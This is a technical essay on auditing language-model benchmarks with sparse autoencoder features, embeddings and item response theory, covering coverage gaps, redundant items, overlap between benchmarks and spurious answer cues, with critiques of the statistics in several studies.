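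The missing features included those for an AI discussing itself, the limits of roleplay, and comments on the user's input. Other poorly covered features included discussions of factual accuracy, regulatory compliance, and an assistant explaining why it needs more information. The researchers conclude that popular benchmarks emphasize obedience but neglect polite refusal and a model's reflection on its own limits.

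That conclusion depends on which ten benchmarks are in the suite. None of them is designed to test refusals, and adding one that is, such as HarmBench, might have changed the conclusion.

Many of the neglected features also describe things an assistant does in its reply. Goodfire trained the SAE on conversations that include the chatbots' replies, but the audit of the ten benchmarks uses only the text of the questions. Exam questions rarely contain an assistant explaining its limitations, so this mismatch probably explains some of the gap. It may not explain all of it, because features for discussing factual accuracy and for rejecting inappropriate requests were still among the least covered in a separate run on Chatbot Arena data that included the responses.

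### Deciding which missing features matter

A feature missing from a benchmark is not necessarily a fault. WinoGrande, for example, doesn't need to cover cooking times or JavaScript. Bohacek and colleagues first use a language model to sort the missing features. They give Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash a list of them and a definition of the benchmark, and ask which features are "absolutely critical" for it. They then inspect the candidates in a web application that shows the items each number is based on.

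This produced some plausible gaps and some debatable ones:

| Benchmark | Missing feature that the study presents as relevant |
|---|---|
| AGI Eval | "The need for thorough and objective assessment of evidence" |
| LogicBench | "Mathematical and logical concepts across multiple languages" |
| Social IQA | "Instructions about how someone should behave or what qualities to embody" |

Weighing evidence seems central to a collection of exams, though an exam question can require it without mentioning it. Whether a logic test needs several languages depends on whether its makers claim to measure logic in general or only in English. The questions in Social IQA are about how people are likely to act or feel, not how they should behave, so its makers could reasonably leave out instructions on conduct.

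#### Judging the whole dictionary

The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge every labelled feature, in batches of 20, against every benchmark. This time they asked whether activating on the feature would plausibly help or hurt accuracy on the benchmark. The table gives the share of features that Gemini judged relevant to each benchmark, including SWE-Bench and Terminal-Bench (a test of command-line work), which are outside the main suite.

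| Benchmark | Llama SAE (45,199 features) | Gemma SAE (16,104 features) |
|---|---|---|
| Vectara | 34.5% | 44.3% |
| AGI Eval | 33.0% | 48.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 53.1% |
| SWE-Bench | 29.4% | 32.0% |
| Social IQA | 20.9% | 22.6% |
| Terminal-Bench | 20.7% | 22.8% |
| LogicBench | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| BBQ | 14.2% | 19.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 11.9% | 15.1% |
| MATH | 11.2% | 13.6% |
| GSM8K | 9.8% | 11.8% |
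| WinoGrande | 4.9% | 8.2% |

Given these shares, many of the features counted in the 30% figure for missing features may be irrelevant to the benchmark. With the Llama SAE, WinoGrande could lack 95% of the dictionary's features and still contain every feature that Gemini considered relevant to it.

The benchmarks come out in nearly the same order with both dictionaries, and Bohacek and colleagues infer that the pattern comes from the benchmarks and not from the SAE. However, Gemini used the same benchmark definitions both times, so the agreement is evidence that its judgments are consistent, but they could still be wrong. The shares also changed a good deal from one dictionary to the other, rising from 30.7% to 53.1% for Natural Questions.

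A small error rate matters a lot for a narrow benchmark. If Gemini wrongly marked one feature in twenty as relevant, it would list 2,260 features for a benchmark that needed none of them. It marked 2,232 for WinoGrande. Before using such a list, an auditor should have people independently label a few hundred features and compare their labels with the model's.

The question put to Gemini is also too broad for finding gaps in content, because spurious cues count as relevant. A feature for the layout of multiple-choice options, for example, could easily help or hurt accuracy, but the lack of a certain layout is not a gap in a history test's content.

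The prompt for the suite as a whole was to identify features critical to evaluating language models, and it included examples of what such features cover. One example was metacognition, described as including the ability to reject responses. Metacognition and refusal were then prominent in the results. The prompt did not affect which features were measured as missing, but it may have affected which of them were highlighted.

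Bohacek and colleagues recommend computing overall statistics on the full dictionary and using filtered lists only to help people inspect the results. This avoids bias from the filter, but it also means that the figure of 314 missing features includes some that no benchmark needs to cover and some of low quality. Whether a missing feature is a gap depends on what the test is for, which can't be determined from activations. An auditor can make that decision less arbitrary by writing down what the construct requires before looking at the missing features, because almost any feature can seem important to someone who already knows it is missing.

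### Two gaps confirmed outside the method

For SWE-Bench and MMLU, the researchers checked their findings against facts that don't depend on an SAE. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of 57 school and professional subjects. For both benchmarks, the reader model was Qwen3-4B, and the features came from transcoders. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to predict the output of part of a layer from its input, using a large dictionary with few features active at once. Only some of these features had labels, and most labels were short fragments.

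On SWE-Bench, the well-covered features included web development code, data plots and code testing. These match Django, matplotlib and pytest, three of the twelve software projects that supply the benchmark's tasks. Compilation and computer security were near the bottom, and none of the twelve projects is a compiler or security tool. The coverage scores therefore agree with the benchmark's known contents at both ends of the ranking.

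However, the list of twelve projects is public, and anyone who read it would quickly notice the same omission, so the result is more useful as a check on the method than as news about SWE-Bench. Someone also had to pick out the two features that sounded like branches of software engineering, because other poorly covered features had labels such as "Random characters and code". SWE-Bench may still contain security tasks even though it has no security project. Django handles passwords and permissions, so a bug report about Django can concern security. An auditor would need to read the Django items to check whether any do.

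For MMLU, the researchers looked for pairs of features that almost never appear together. One such pair was "Historical events and organizations" and "Saudi Arabia/Middle East", so they thought the test might have no questions on the Arab Spring. Another was "Cuba" and "invasions or military conflict", which suggested that the Cuban Missile Crisis might also be missing. A keyword search and a manual review found no question on either subject.

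The manual review is important because a keyword search for "Arab Spring" could miss a question about the 2011 uprisings in Tunisia and Egypt that never uses those words. The search and the review together establish that the benchmark lacks questions on the Arab Spring. A low score for historical events together with Saudi Arabia doesn't establish this, because it could equally reflect a lack of questions on the 1973 oil embargo or the Gulf War.

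The number of possible pairs is also a problem. The feature numbers in this dictionary run past 159,000, which allows more than ten billion pairs, and nearly all of them will have almost no joint coverage in any benchmark. The researchers picked two pairs that suggested famous events. This was a sensible way to generate guesses, but it can't show whether the Cuban Missile Crisis is a more serious omission than thousands of others.

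How much the omission matters depends on what the score is for. A test of 57 subjects has to leave out most historical events, and adding or removing one will hardly change how models rank by average score. The omission matters more to someone who wants to know whether a model can answer questions about recent Middle Eastern politics.

### When the feature is missing but the content isn't

Bohacek and colleagues repeated the ten-benchmark analysis with an SAE for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama trained to imitate a reasoning model. One of the features missing from the whole suite was labelled "mathematical reasoning and trigonometry". But the suite includes MATH, whose precalculus problems contain plenty of trigonometry, so a missing feature is not enough to show that the content is missing.

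A trigonometry feature may be inactive on the MATH problems because its label is wrong or too broad, because it activates on worked reasoning rather than on problem statements, or because the dictionary has several trigonometry features and the problems activate the others. Near-duplicate features are common. When the researchers looked in the Llama dictionary for features related to derivatives, they found one for differentiation notation, another for step-by-step explanations of differentiation and a third for step-by-step derivations, "especially differentiation". A calculus test could fail to activate one of the three and still cover the subject thoroughly. An auditor can therefore group features with similar labels and report a subject as missing only when the whole group is inactive.

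A test can also measure an ability that its text never mentions. "Discussions of factual accuracy and consistency checking" is one of the least covered features in the ten-benchmark suite, even though the suite includes Vectara to check whether summaries are factually consistent with their sources. Vectara's prompts contain documents to summarise, which can test accuracy without discussing it.

#### A comparison with direct judgements

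A comparison in the appendix to the Competency Gaps paper lets us examine this problem across several benchmarks. Li and colleagues built Arena-Hard-Auto, a tool for picking hard test prompts, which uses a language model to judge whether each item has certain qualities, including problem-solving (the item requires an active solution) and creativity (it calls for a creative approach). Bohacek and colleagues used another language model to match each quality to SAE features, then computed the average coverage of those features.

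| Benchmark | Items judged to need problem-solving | Coverage of matching features | Items judged to need creativity | Coverage of matching features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 99% | 0.03 | 0% | 0.06 |
| BBQ | 78% | 0.02 | 1% | 0.22 |
| Social IQA | 89% | 0.01 | 15% | 0.04 |
| Vectara | 99% | 0.38 | 1% | 0.98 |

On all four benchmarks, the features for creativity had higher coverage than those for problem-solving, although the language model judged that far more items required problem-solving than creativity. In GSM8K, which consists entirely of math word problems, 30 of the features matched to problem-solving counted as missing. Some of the disagreement may come from poor matching or a lenient judge, since almost any test question could be said to require problem-solving. But the features also respond to what is in the text, and a word problem about pens contains objects, people and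 perhaps a small story, with no mention of solving problems. Higher coverage for creativity therefore doesn't mean that GSM8K tests creativity more than problem-solving.

The opposite error is to treat a topic as tested when it is only mentioned. The football features probably get much of their coverage from news articles that a benchmark uses as source documents. To summarise a match report, a model must get the score and the scorers right, but it can do this without prior knowledge of football. A WinoGrande sentence about a surgeon and a patient would likewise activate medical features, though the model only has to work out who "she" refers to.

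Vectara's high coverage probably has the same cause. It is the only benchmark that activated more than 70% of the features. Its items contain whole documents, so its text is far more varied than that of a benchmark of single sentences. Someone choosing a single benchmark by coverage would pick Vectara as the broadest of the ten, although it tests one fairly narrow ability on text about many subjects.

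An auditor can check whether an item tests a subject or only mentions it by applying the same analysis to each part of the item separately. If a football feature activates on the source document but never on the question or the reference answer, the item probably doesn't test knowledge of football. For important subjects, the auditor should also read the items with the highest values for the feature and ask whether someone who doesn't know the subject could answer them.

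### Content that has no feature

An SAE's dictionary lacks concepts that the model doesn't represent, and it can also lack some that the model represents well. An audit can't report either kind as missing from a benchmark.

Goodfire removed toxic features from the Llama 3.1 8B SAE before releasing it, and gives access to them only to safety researchers who ask. The public version therefore can't show whether a safety benchmark leaves out threats or slurs. The ten-benchmark study used this version and found that its suite neglects polite refusals. The SAE still had features for refusing, but it had lost features for some of the content that models should refuse.

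Features without usable labels cause a similar problem. If the study did leave out about 20,000 of the Llama SAE's features for this reason, any subject that only those features represent would not appear in the results. Even if the study had kept them, an auditor who found that a benchmark lacked an unlabeled feature would not know what content was missing.

The SAE's training text also limits which gaps it can help find, because a subject that people rarely raise with a chatbot is less likely to have its own feature. The method is therefore better at finding subjects that chat users discuss but benchmarks leave out than subjects missing from both. A specialist test, for example on nuclear engineering or maritime law, could have large gaps that no feature is specific enough to reveal.

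An auditor can work around these limits by starting from what the benchmark is meant to measure. For a safety benchmark, the auditor can list the kinds of harmful request it should include, then search the items for each kind using keywords, dense embeddings and SAE features. If the searches find no threats and the SAE dictionary has no feature for them, the auditor has found a gap that the coverage scores could not have revealed.

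## Finding redundant items and overlapping benchmarks

A benchmark may contain the same problem many times. Running a model on every copy takes time and money, and a subject with hundreds of copies counts for more in the average score than a subject with ten. An auditor can look for repetition in the items, using embeddings or SAE features, or in records of which models answered which items correctly. The two methods can give different results, because two questions that read alike may not be equally hard.

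### Embedding clusters in a telecom test set

In *Less Is More* (2026), Song, Li and colleagues at ZTE, a network equipment maker, looked for repetition in 109,043 test questions about the 3GPP mobile network standards. They wanted a method for new fields where few models have been tested yet.

They started with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and trained it further on 508,869 questions from the same source, which raised its accuracy on the test from 54.0% to 71.3%. For each test question, they took the retrained model's final-layer activation at the last token and scaled it to length one to get the question's embedding. They then grouped the embeddings into 100 clusters with k-means.

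To check how distinct the clusters were, they computed a silhouette score. For one item, let $a$ be the average distance to the other items in its cluster and $b$ the average distance to the items in the nearest other cluster:

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

An item scores close to 1 when it is much nearer to its own cluster than to any other, and about 0 when it lies on the border between two. The average was 0.67, which is the score of an item three times as far from the nearest other cluster as from its own. Song and colleagues also found that 68.3% of the questions were within 0.5 of their cluster's centre, and 5.2% were more than 1.2 away. For comparison, two vectors of length one that are 0.5 apart have a cosine similarity of 0.875.

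Song and colleagues concluded that the test contains many near-duplicates, such as rewordings of a question about why a radio link fails when a phone moves between cells. But the silhouette score shows only that the test has distinct subjects. The average cluster holds about 1,090 questions, which could all concern handovers between cells and still ask for hundreds of different facts. Confirming that the test repeats questions would require comparing the items within each cluster or reading a sample of them.

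To shorten the test, they divided each cluster into five bands by distance from the centre and kept 10% of the questions in each band. Their rule for looser clusters is to keep 20% to 30%. The table gives five models' accuracy on the full test, on the chosen tenth and on a baseline tenth.

| Model | Full test | Chosen tenth | Baseline tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.0% | 55.1% | 53.0% |
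| Qwen3-1.7B after the extra training | 71.3% | 72.5% | 77.7% |
| NTele-R2-8B | 59.5% | 59.1% | 58.1% |
| EDU-32B | 67.1% | 67.6% | 64.6% |
| NTele-Omni-7B | 59.5% | 58.9% | 57.9% |

Every score on the chosen tenth came within 1.2 percentage points of the full score, and Song and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between the two rankings. The baseline tenth ranks the five models in the same order, so its Spearman correlation is the same.

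A random tenth of the questions would probably have matched the full scores more closely than the chosen tenth did. It would contain about 10,900 questions, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.4 points and a typical error of about 0.35. The chosen tenth was off by 0.7 points on average. Taking the same share from every group should be at least about as accurate as random sampling, so the extra error may have another source, such as randomness in the models' answers.

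Song and colleagues describe the baseline in one place as random sampling and in another as sampling with embeddings from the model before retraining. The baseline overestimated the retrained model's score by 6.4 points, or about 15 standard errors, so it can't have been a plain random sample. Their method did better than this baseline, but the experiment doesn't show whether the clustering helped.

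### Similar wording and different difficulty

When an auditor keeps one item to stand for a cluster, the score stays accurate only if models do about equally well on all the cluster's items. Similar embeddings don't guarantee this. For example, the question about Gina, who has ten pairs of socks, two of them red, could be changed to ask how many red pairs she must buy for half of her socks to be red. The answer is six, which gives her eight red pairs out of sixteen. The text is nearly the same as in the original question, but the solver now has to set up an equation in which the total changes too. A weak model could easily get the original percentage question right and this one wrong.

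The choice of item within a cluster also matters, because the item nearest the centre has the most typical wording and may be easier than the unusual ones at the edge. The distance bands that Song and colleagues used guard against this.

*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, warns that items with diverse embeddings may still test similar abilities. For example, a question about a candidate's share of the vote and one about the share of blue thread in a box may be far apart in embedding space because their wording differs, although both need only one division.

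One remedy is to compare how models solve the items. *CoT-Core* (2026) groups items by a model's written reasoning. At most test sizes, small tests built from these groups were more representative than those built from clusters of question embeddings or random samples. The size of the improvement depended on the benchmark's difficulty. *Learning More from Less* (2026) uses a model's internal activations instead, on the grounds that they carry more information than right and wrong answers and don't require running many models.

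### The redundancy score in Qwen-Scope

*Qwen-Scope* treats a benchmark as redundant if a small random part of it ranks models in the same order as the whole. To compare two rankings of $M$ models, the Qwen team use Kendall's tau. If $C$ is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders, then

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{M(M-1)/2}$$

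Four models make six pairs. If a subset reverses one pair and preserves the other five, $\tau$ is 4/6, or 0.67. The share of preserved pairs is always $(\tau+1)/2$, which is 5/6 here.

Let $\tau_n$ be the average of $\tau$ over random subsets of $n$ items. It starts near zero and rises towards 1 as $n$ approaches the full number of items, $N$. The performance-based redundancy is the average height of this curve:

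$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\tau_n$$

An auditor can compute $R$ only after running every model on the whole benchmark, which is the cost that a shorter test is supposed to avoid. The Qwen team therefore replace the ranking curve with a feature curve. Let $c_n$ be the average share of the benchmark's features that $n$ random items activate, counting a feature only if it is active at an item's last token. If $F$ is the number of distinct features the whole benchmark activates, the feature redundancy is

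$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{n=1}^{N} c_n$$

This equals the average height of the feature curve multiplied by $N/F$. Two tests of equal size whose feature counts grow in a straight line have the same average height, even if one activates 1,000 features in total and the other 2,000. Multiplying by $N/F$ gives the test with fewer features the higher redundancy.

Suppose a test has three items with the feature sets {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 2, 3}, so it activates four features in total. Each item covers three of them. The three pairs of items cover four, three and four features, or 3.67 on average. In a second test, the three items have three features each and share none, so the total is nine.

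| Items drawn | Average features, overlapping test | $c_n$ | Average features, disjoint test | $c_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 3.67 | 0.92 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.00 | 9 | 1.00 |
| Sum of $c_n$ | | 2.67 | | 2.00 |

Dividing each sum by the number of distinct features gives a redundancy of 2.67/4 = 0.67 for the overlapping test and 2/9 = 0.22 for the disjoint one. The score can exceed 1. For example, a thousand identical items with 50 features each would score 20.

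Both curves describe random subsets, so the score can help an auditor decide how many items to remove from a benchmark, but not which ones.

#### How much the number of items explains

The Qwen team computed both kinds of redundancy for 17 benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, code, multilingual questions and reasoning from material in the prompt. The models were 26 pre-trained checkpoints (saved versions of a model) that differed in amount of training and mixture of training data. The Spearman correlation between $R$ and $\hat{R}$ was about 0.85. *Qwen-Scope* concludes that features can replace model runs.

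However, both quantities tend to grow with the number of items. Suppose a ranking becomes nearly stable at 500 items. Half of the ranking curve lies beyond that point in a 1,000-item benchmark, and 95% does in a 10,000-item benchmark. The larger benchmark has a higher $R$ even if its items are of the same kind.

The formula for the feature score includes the number of items, $N$, so a longer test can score higher than a shorter one drawn from the same question bank. For example, a test of 1,000 items might activate 20,000 features with an average coverage of 0.8, for a score of 0.8 × 1,000/20,000 = 0.04. A test of 10,000 items from the same bank might activate 30,000 features with an average coverage of 0.9, for a score of 0.9 × 10,000/30,000 = 0.30. The number of features grows more slowly than the number of items because later items mostly activate features that earlier ones have already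 activated.

The larger test is more redundant in one sense, since its makers could remove a larger share of its items. But counting items doesn't require an SAE, so the useful result would be that $\hat{R}$ predicts $R$ better than the number of items does. *Qwen-Scope* doesn't report that comparison.

In two cases, redundancy doesn't follow benchmark size. GSM8K, with 1,319 items, scores as more redundant than MMLU-Redux, with 3,000, and SuperGPQA has fairly low redundancy despite its 26,529 items. The score therefore measures more than size, but size could still explain the rest of the correlation. If redundancy followed size exactly across 17 benchmarks, except that the largest one dropped to the middle of the order, the two would still have a Spearman correlation of 0.91. A fairer test would draw the same number of items from every benchmark, say 100, and check whether the feature coverage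 of those items predicts how well they rank the models.

#### Checkpoints from one developer

The 26 checkpoints are also an easy group to rank. A checkpoint with more training tends to be better at everything, so a few items on almost any subject will place an early checkpoint below a late one. Models from different developers are more likely to have different strengths, such as code or Chinese history, so a small subset could reverse their order by including a few more items on one subject.

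According to the survey by Ling and colleagues, redundancy depends on the models being evaluated and on the result the shorter test has to reproduce. A subset may preserve the overall ranking and still distort the gaps between scores or reverse two close models. A measure based only on the items cannot account for changes in the models, because $\hat{R}$ stays the same when the group of models changes and $R$ does not. The correlation of 0.85 is therefore evidence about the Qwen team's intended use, in which a developer compares its own training runs. Someone choosing among finished models from several companies would need to repeat the test with those models, and preferably with another SAE.

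### Overlap between benchmarks

The same feature sets can show how much one benchmark repeats another. *Qwen-Scope* defines the overlap of benchmark 1 with benchmark 2 as the share of benchmark 1's features that benchmark 2 also activates:

$$\text{overlap}(D_1, D_2) = \frac{|F(D_1)\cap F(D_2)|}{|F(D_1)|}$$

The percentage of overlap between two benchmarks depends on which one's features are used as the total. MATH activates 63% of GSM8K's features, while GSM8K activates 10% of MATH's. The shared features are the same in both cases, so MATH must activate about 6.3 times as many features as GSM8K.

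*Qwen-Scope* explains the asymmetry by saying that competition mathematics includes most of elementary mathematics but not the reverse. Some of the asymmetry must also come from size. MATH has about four times as many test items as GSM8K, so it activates more features, and a larger set of features will include more of any smaller set by chance. Some features also activate on nearly every text, which raises the overlap between any two benchmarks. To judge whether 63% is high, an auditor would need the figure for a benchmark of similar size on an unrelated subject.

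Other overlaps are also plausible. The code benchmarks EvalPlus, MBPP and MultiPL-E form a cluster. The broad knowledge tests MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA cover 56% to 68% of the features of TheoremQA, which requires applying theorems. Bohacek and colleagues consider heavy overlap within a benchmark suite undesirable.

The Qwen team then checked whether benchmarks with similar features give models similar scores. For each pair of benchmarks, they measured feature overlap by dividing the number of shared features by the smaller of the two benchmarks' feature totals. They measured score similarity with the Pearson correlation between the models' results on the two benchmarks. Across 28 pairs, feature overlap and score similarity had a Pearson correlation of 0.68.

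They attribute part of the mismatch to general ability. Models that have trained longer improve on every benchmark at once, so scores on unrelated benchmarks rise together. To remove this effect, they treated MMLU as a measure of general ability and computed a partial correlation. If $\rho_{12}$ is the score correlation between two benchmarks, and $\rho_{1M}$ and $\rho_{2M}$ are their correlations with MMLU, then

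$$\rho_{12\cdot M} = \frac{\rho_{12}-\rho_{1M}\,\rho_{2M}}{\sqrt{1-\rho_{1M}^2}\,\sqrt{1-\rho_{2M}^2}}$$

With this correction, the correlation with feature overlap rose from 0.68 to 0.76. The Spearman figure rose from 0.61 to 0.71.

The rise fits the Qwen team's explanation, but the numbers are less reliable than they look. The 28 pairs come from only eight benchmarks, so one unusual benchmark affects seven pairs. Also, when all the scores move together, a small change in the benchmarks' correlations with MMLU can change the partial correlation a lot. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.95 with each other and at 0.90 with MMLU, their partial correlation is 0.74. If they correlate at 0.97 with MMLU instead, it is 0.15. With 26 checkpoints, chance alone could produce all or much of the difference between 0.90 and 0.97.

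#### Whether MATH can replace GSM8K

*Qwen-Scope* recommends keeping benchmarks that share few features and considering merging those that share many. For example, it says that a suite with MATH "can safely drop GSM8K with little loss of discriminative information". But according to the overlap figure, 37% of GSM8K's features are absent from MATH.

Whether that matters depends on what the missing features are. GSM8K's questions are word problems about shopping, cooking and pocket money, so many of the missing features probably concern people and everyday objects, which a mathematics test doesn't need. Others may concern turning a story into a calculation, which is arguably part of what GSM8K tests. An auditor could settle this by reading the missing features' labels and the items that activate them.

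Even if GSM8K and MATH overlapped completely in their features, they wouldn't be interchangeable, because the features don't show how hard an item is. Two weak models might score 40% and 70% on GSM8K but both score close to zero on MATH, so only GSM8K would separate them. The reverse could be true for two strong models.

A better argument for dropping GSM8K is that, as the Qwen team found, its scores correlate strongly with scores on many other benchmarks, including those that share few features with it. Its results may therefore add little when a developer ranks successive checkpoints. But the same argument would apply to other benchmarks that track general ability, and it doesn't depend on feature overlap.

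The direct test of whether GSM8K is redundant is to predict its scores from the other benchmarks and measure the errors. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) does this for 133 benchmarks and examines what makes a benchmark hard to predict, such as having few recorded scores or no closely related benchmark. In their survey, Ling and colleagues caution that relationships between benchmarks learned from past results may not hold for new models. They recommend testing predictions on models that weren't used to learn those relationships, and running a benchmark in full if its predictions are unreliable.

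### Choosing items from models' past answers

Records of past answers show directly which items are redundant for ranking. In this invented table, 1 means that a model answered correctly.

| Question | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What percent of Gina's socks are red? | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| What percent of Candy's thread is blue? | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| How many red pairs must Gina buy? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

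The questions about the percentages of socks and thread have identical rows, so removing either one wouldn't change the ranking. The question about buying socks separates model D from B and C, although it is worded much like the question about Gina's red socks.

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, turns such a table into a model of items and test-takers. Each item $i$ has a difficulty $b_i$ and a discrimination $a_i$, which is how sharply it separates strong from weak. Each model $m$ has an ability $\theta_m$. The probability of a correct answer is

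$$P_{im} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_m-b_i)}}$$

For an item with difficulty 1 and discrimination 2, a model of ability 0 has a 12% chance of answering correctly, a model of ability 1 has 50%, and a model of ability 2 has 88%. The information one answer gives about ability is $a_i^2 P_{im}(1-P_{im})$. This equals 1 for a model of ability 1 but 0.07 for a model of ability 3, which would almost certainly answer correctly even if its ability were slightly higher or lower.

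Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues applied this method to language models in tinyBenchmarks (2024). A program uses the records of earlier models to select a small set of items. A new model answers only those items, and the program estimates its ability and uses the estimate to predict its results on all the other items. A variant called GP-IRT combines these predictions with a weighted average over clusters of similar items.

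#### Comparisons with random sampling

In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 11 methods, including GP-IRT, for estimating a new model's accuracy on a full benchmark from its results on 50 items. They used 19 benchmarks with results from at least 84 models each, and measured how far the estimates were from the actual accuracy. In one test, the known and new models were random samples from the same group. In the other, the known models were the weaker half and the new ones the top 30%.

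| Method, using 50 items | Average error, similar models | Average error, stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 points | 4.6 points |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| GP-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Corrected predictions (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

When the new models resembled the known ones, choosing items carefully mattered less than learning how scores on the sample relate to the full score. A regression on random items beat GP-IRT. But the learned relationship did not hold for stronger models, where the regression's error was three times that of a plain average. The AIPW method predicts the new model's result on every item from the known models' results, then corrects those predictions using the new model's answers on a random sample. Even for stronger models, it beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, though only by 13% on average.

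Zhang and colleagues also say that random sampling with twice as many items beats every other method, even when the models are similar, but their averages don't fully support this. The average error was 3.3 points with 100 random items and 2.9 with the regression on 50 items. The claim does hold for stronger models, where the error was 3.1 points with 100 random items and 4.0 with the best other method on 50.

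*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) found that choosing items in a more principled way and using a more flexible regression can beat these strong random baselines. So item choice has some effect, at least when records of suitable models exist.

Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, explain why random samples usually work and occasionally fail badly. Models make many of the same mistakes, partly because they share training data and designs, so if a sample happens to be too easy, it's too easy for nearly all of them. Let the sample have $k$ of the benchmark's $N$ items, let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of a model's scores on single items, and let $\rho$ be the average correlation between models' item scores. The error common to $M$ models has a standard deviation of

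$$s = \sqrt{\frac{N-k}{k(N-1)}}\;\sigma\,\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}}$$

For a sample of 100 items from a benchmark of 1,000, with $\sigma$ = 0.5 and $\rho$ = 0.4, the standard error for one model is 4.7 points, and the part common to a large group of models is 3.0 points. Testing more models doesn't remove this common error. However, it moves every score in the same direction, so it harms the ranking less than the scores. This may partly explain why a short test can pass a ranking check easily.

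Their method, BestRand, draws 128 random subsets from a pool four times the size of the final test. It runs five models on the pool and keeps the subset on which their average scores are closest to those on the full pool. With a tenth of the items, the average error across 44 text benchmarks was 2.7 points for BestRand, 3.0 for a clustering method called ZipBench, 3.2 for random sampling and 3.3 for tinyBenchmarks. When the researchers built the tests with older models and applied them to newer ones, the error was 1.7 points for BestRand, 2.0 for random sampling and slightly higher for ZipBench and tinyBenchmarks.

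These results come from BestRand's own developers, who gave each method records from only five models, which is very little data for fitting item response theory. With records from hundreds of models, the learning methods caught up.

The same study found that most methods that use no model answers had much larger errors. *Zipbench* (2026) likewise concludes that working without any performance records is unlikely to give reliable results. Embeddings and SAE features are therefore weak tools for choosing a short test whose score must match the full one. A few models' answers, or a larger random sample, will usually work better. Embeddings and features are more useful for explaining redundancy that an auditor has already found, or for examining a benchmark that nobody has run yet.

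Adaptive testing chooses each item based on the model's earlier answers, as some computerised exams do. It can require many fewer items, but the model has to answer them in sequence, and every model gets a different test, which makes results harder to compare and reproduce.

### When repeated items are useful

Several similar items give a more precise result than one. As *Enough Is Enough*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out, precision grows in proportion to the number of items only if the items are independent apart from the ability they measure. Correlated items add less, though they still add something. Suppose a test has 100 kinds of question with 10 versions of each, and the scores on versions of the same kind have a correlation of 0.6. The 1,000 items are then worth

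$$\frac{1000}{1+(10-1)\times 0.6} \approx 156$$

independent ones. For a model with 50% accuracy, the standard error is 4 points. If an auditor removes nine of every ten versions, it rises to 5 points. The shorter test costs a tenth as much, so the loss may be worth accepting during development.

Removing items is harder to justify when two models have similar scores. If their results differ on 10% of items, the standard error of the gap between them is about 1 point with 1,000 independent items and 3.2 points with 100, so the shorter test would miss a real gap of 2 points that the longer one would detect. In their survey, Ling and colleagues find no reduction that is safe for every benchmark, and they recommend leaving a comparison unresolved when the remaining items can't separate two models.

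Reworded copies can also expose memorisation. Song and colleagues propose rewording the questions in their shortened test without changing their meaning. If a model does much worse on the reworded versions, it may have seen the originals during training. A program that deletes near-duplicates would remove the items needed for this check.

An auditor should also decide whether the shorter test is meant to reproduce the old score or improve on it. If half of a mathematics test is percentage questions, a subset that reproduces the score has to keep that proportion, as Song and colleagues' sampling does. Cutting the percentage questions to a tenth of the test would change the scores and possibly the ranking. In their survey, Ling and colleagues call this benchmark repair and say that whoever does it must validate the result as a new benchmark.

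## Finding spurious cues and breaking scores down by feature

A benchmark can cover its subject well, without repetition, and still contain spurious cues that give away the answers. An auditor can look for these cues using only the items and their reference answers. With a model's score on each item, the auditor can also calculate how well the model does on the items where each feature is active, and look for weaknesses that don't show in the average score.

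### Features that predict the correct answer

For a multiple-choice test with a separate vector for each option, let $C$ be the set of correct options, $W$ the set of wrong ones, and $z_{o,j}$ the value of feature $j$ for option $o$. The simplest sign of a cue is a large difference between the two averages:

$$d_j = \left|\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{o\in C} z_{o,j} - \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{o\in W} z_{o,j}\right|$$

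In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used this difference to choose SAE features for 113 classification tasks, such as telling front-page headlines from others. They trained a simple classifier on the chosen features and scored it by AUC. For a feature in a multiple-choice test, AUC is the chance that the feature has a higher value on a random correct option than on a random wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the feature predicts no better than chance, and 1 means it separates correct from wrong options perfectly.

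Suppose a test has four options per question, and a feature for careful qualification is active on 30% of the correct options and 10% of the wrong ones. Its AUC is only 0.6, but a model with no knowledge of the subject could pick an option with the feature whenever there is one, and guess otherwise. If the feature appears independently in each option, this model gets about 39% of the questions right, compared with 25% for guessing.

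An SAE dictionary is so large that some features will seem predictive by chance. If none of 65,536 features were related to the answer, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would still flag about 655 of them. The auditor should therefore pick suspicious features using half of the questions and measure their AUC on the other half.

#### Telling a cue from the content

A feature can predict the answer because it is part of what the test measures. In one task, the classifier had to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. Kantamneni and colleagues took the eight features with the largest differences and had one language model label them and another rank the labels by relevance to the task. "Mentions of living rooms" came first, and a feature for objects and materials in scientific experiments came last. The last feature presumably predicted the answer because of an accident in the example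 sentences.

The researchers then tested the classifier on altered data, in this case sentences in another language. Using only the most relevant feature instead of all eight raised the AUC by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on a logical entailment task. Removing features that look irrelevant can therefore make a classifier more reliable on new data, though the gains were small.

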